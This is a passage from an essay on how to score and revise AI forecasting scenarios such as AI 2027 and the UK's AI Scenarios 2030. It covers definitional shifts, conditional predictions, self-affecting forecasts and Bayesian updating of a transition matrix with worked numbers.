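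Changing a definition can make a forecast look better or worse with no change in the world. The early-2026 grading, for example, gave AI's effect on research a pace of only 17%. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, and AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for that period. One of the story's writers said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision explained the low pace more than slow growth did. Suppose the story had AI speeding up research 1.2-fold at the start of a year and 1.4-fold at the end, while the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. The growth was the same, but reality ended the year where the story began it, so the measured pace is zero. A modeller can avoid this by grading the level and the growth separately.

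Many predictions depend on a condition, and some of those conditions never hold. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, for example, assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it will be neither right nor wrong if a long pause begins early that year. The modeller should leave such predictions out of the score and report how many were excluded for this reason. Forecasters also need to define the condition in advance so that they can't blame any miss on a slowdown. They could require, for instance, that the largest training runs at the leading companies not halt for three months or more.

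Each row of a transition matrix gives probabilities conditional on the current state, so if the world stays in Continued for ten years, we learn nothing about the 20% chance of leaving Slowed.

A forecast can also change what people do. Suppose a forecaster gives Take-off a 60% chance next year, and the warning creates a 50% chance that governments impose a pause, which would cut the chance of Take-off to 10%. The true chance is then 35%. If no Take-off comes, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, although it may have been correct for a world without a pause and may have helped to bring the pause about. Alarming forecasts could also make Take-off more likely by convincing investors or rival governments that they must hurry. The forecaster can reduce this problem by publishing three numbers: the chance of a pause, and the chance of Take-off with and without one. After the year ends,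 the forecaster can score the chance of a pause and whichever of the other two matches what happened.

### Exploring instead of predicting

Scenario writers often reply that their stories explore possible futures and don't predict one. This is a good answer for the details of a story. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to be true, while specific ones are useful to work through even if each is unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of getting them all right. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the understanding of AI behind the story.

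Some parts of a scenario are easier to grade as forecasts than others. *AI 2027* states that it aims for "predictive accuracy" and gives 2027 as the writers' most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, though their median dates were later. Its pace and main sequence of events are therefore fair to grade. Its endings are harder to grade, since the writers chose the slowdown ending to show how humans might keep control.

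The defence applies better to the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which gives no probabilities. It covers the statements that each of the five futures is plausible and that a particular policy would cope badly in one of them. It doesn't cover the choice of five. If 2030 turns out to resemble one of the eight coherent futures that the experts voted out, departments will have tested their plans against the wrong set. It also doesn't cover claims about causes. In the Open Frontier scenario, a conflict disrupts supply chains and slows progress, so a conflict that disrupted supply chains without slowing progress would count against the scenario's reasoning.

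The defence stops applying to simulations once someone treats their percentages as chances. Ross avoids this by declining to treat them that way, but a modeller who does the same can't later tell a minister that a policy would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%.

### Revising the odds after each year

When a year ends, the modeller can update the matrix by adding the observed transition to the pseudo-counts behind it. If the modeller trusts the illustrative Continued row (10% Slowed, 80% Continued, 10% Take-off) as much as ten years of data, the pseudo-counts are 1, 8 and 1. A year that starts in Continued and ends in Slowed changes them to 2, 8 and 1, so the chance of slowing rises from 10% to 2/11, or 18%. Each year changes only the row for the state in which it began.

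| Confidence in the original row, in years of data | Chance of moving to Slowed, after one such move | Chance of Take-off, after five years in Continued |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 12% | 8.9% |

The modeller should fix the confidence before the first year ends, because it determines how much each surprise matters.

This method adjusts the numbers but keeps the form of the model, and the form can matter more. Suppose the modeller thinks constant odds and rising odds of Take-off are equally likely to be right, and the world then spends five years in Continued. That record favours constant odds by 1.15 to 1, so the probability that they are right rises to 53%. But the rising version now gives a 24% chance of Take-off in the next year, while the constant version still gives 10%, so the weighted average is 16.5%. The pseudo-counts lowered the chance from 10% to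 6.7% after the same five years, because each year without Take-off counted as evidence that it is rare.

Intermediate predictions can help settle which version is right. The rising version assumes that progress builds up towards Take-off, so if it is right, we should see changes such as AI doing a larger share of AI research each year. If measurements of that share favoured the rising version by 3 to 1, the chance of Take-off in the sixth year would be 20%.

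When a result is very surprising, modellers should check the model as well as update its probabilities. After an observation that their model had given a probability below 4%, Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated worlds that matched it, but also looked for mistakes in the model and compared it with simpler methods. Modellers can set a rule for this in advance, such as reviewing the equations whenever a result had a probability below 5%. But with 20 independent predictions a year, about one result that unlikely could occur by chance, so the review should look for several surprises in the same direction.

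The AI Futures Project's revisions show that an update can be small. In August 2026, Kokotajlo noted that if events ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He gave these estimates a small weight relative to his other methods and moved his forecast one month earlier.

Modellers should keep every old version of the model and continue scoring it. If the unrevised 2026 version has a better total score in 2030 than the version they revised every year, the revisions were mostly responses to noise.
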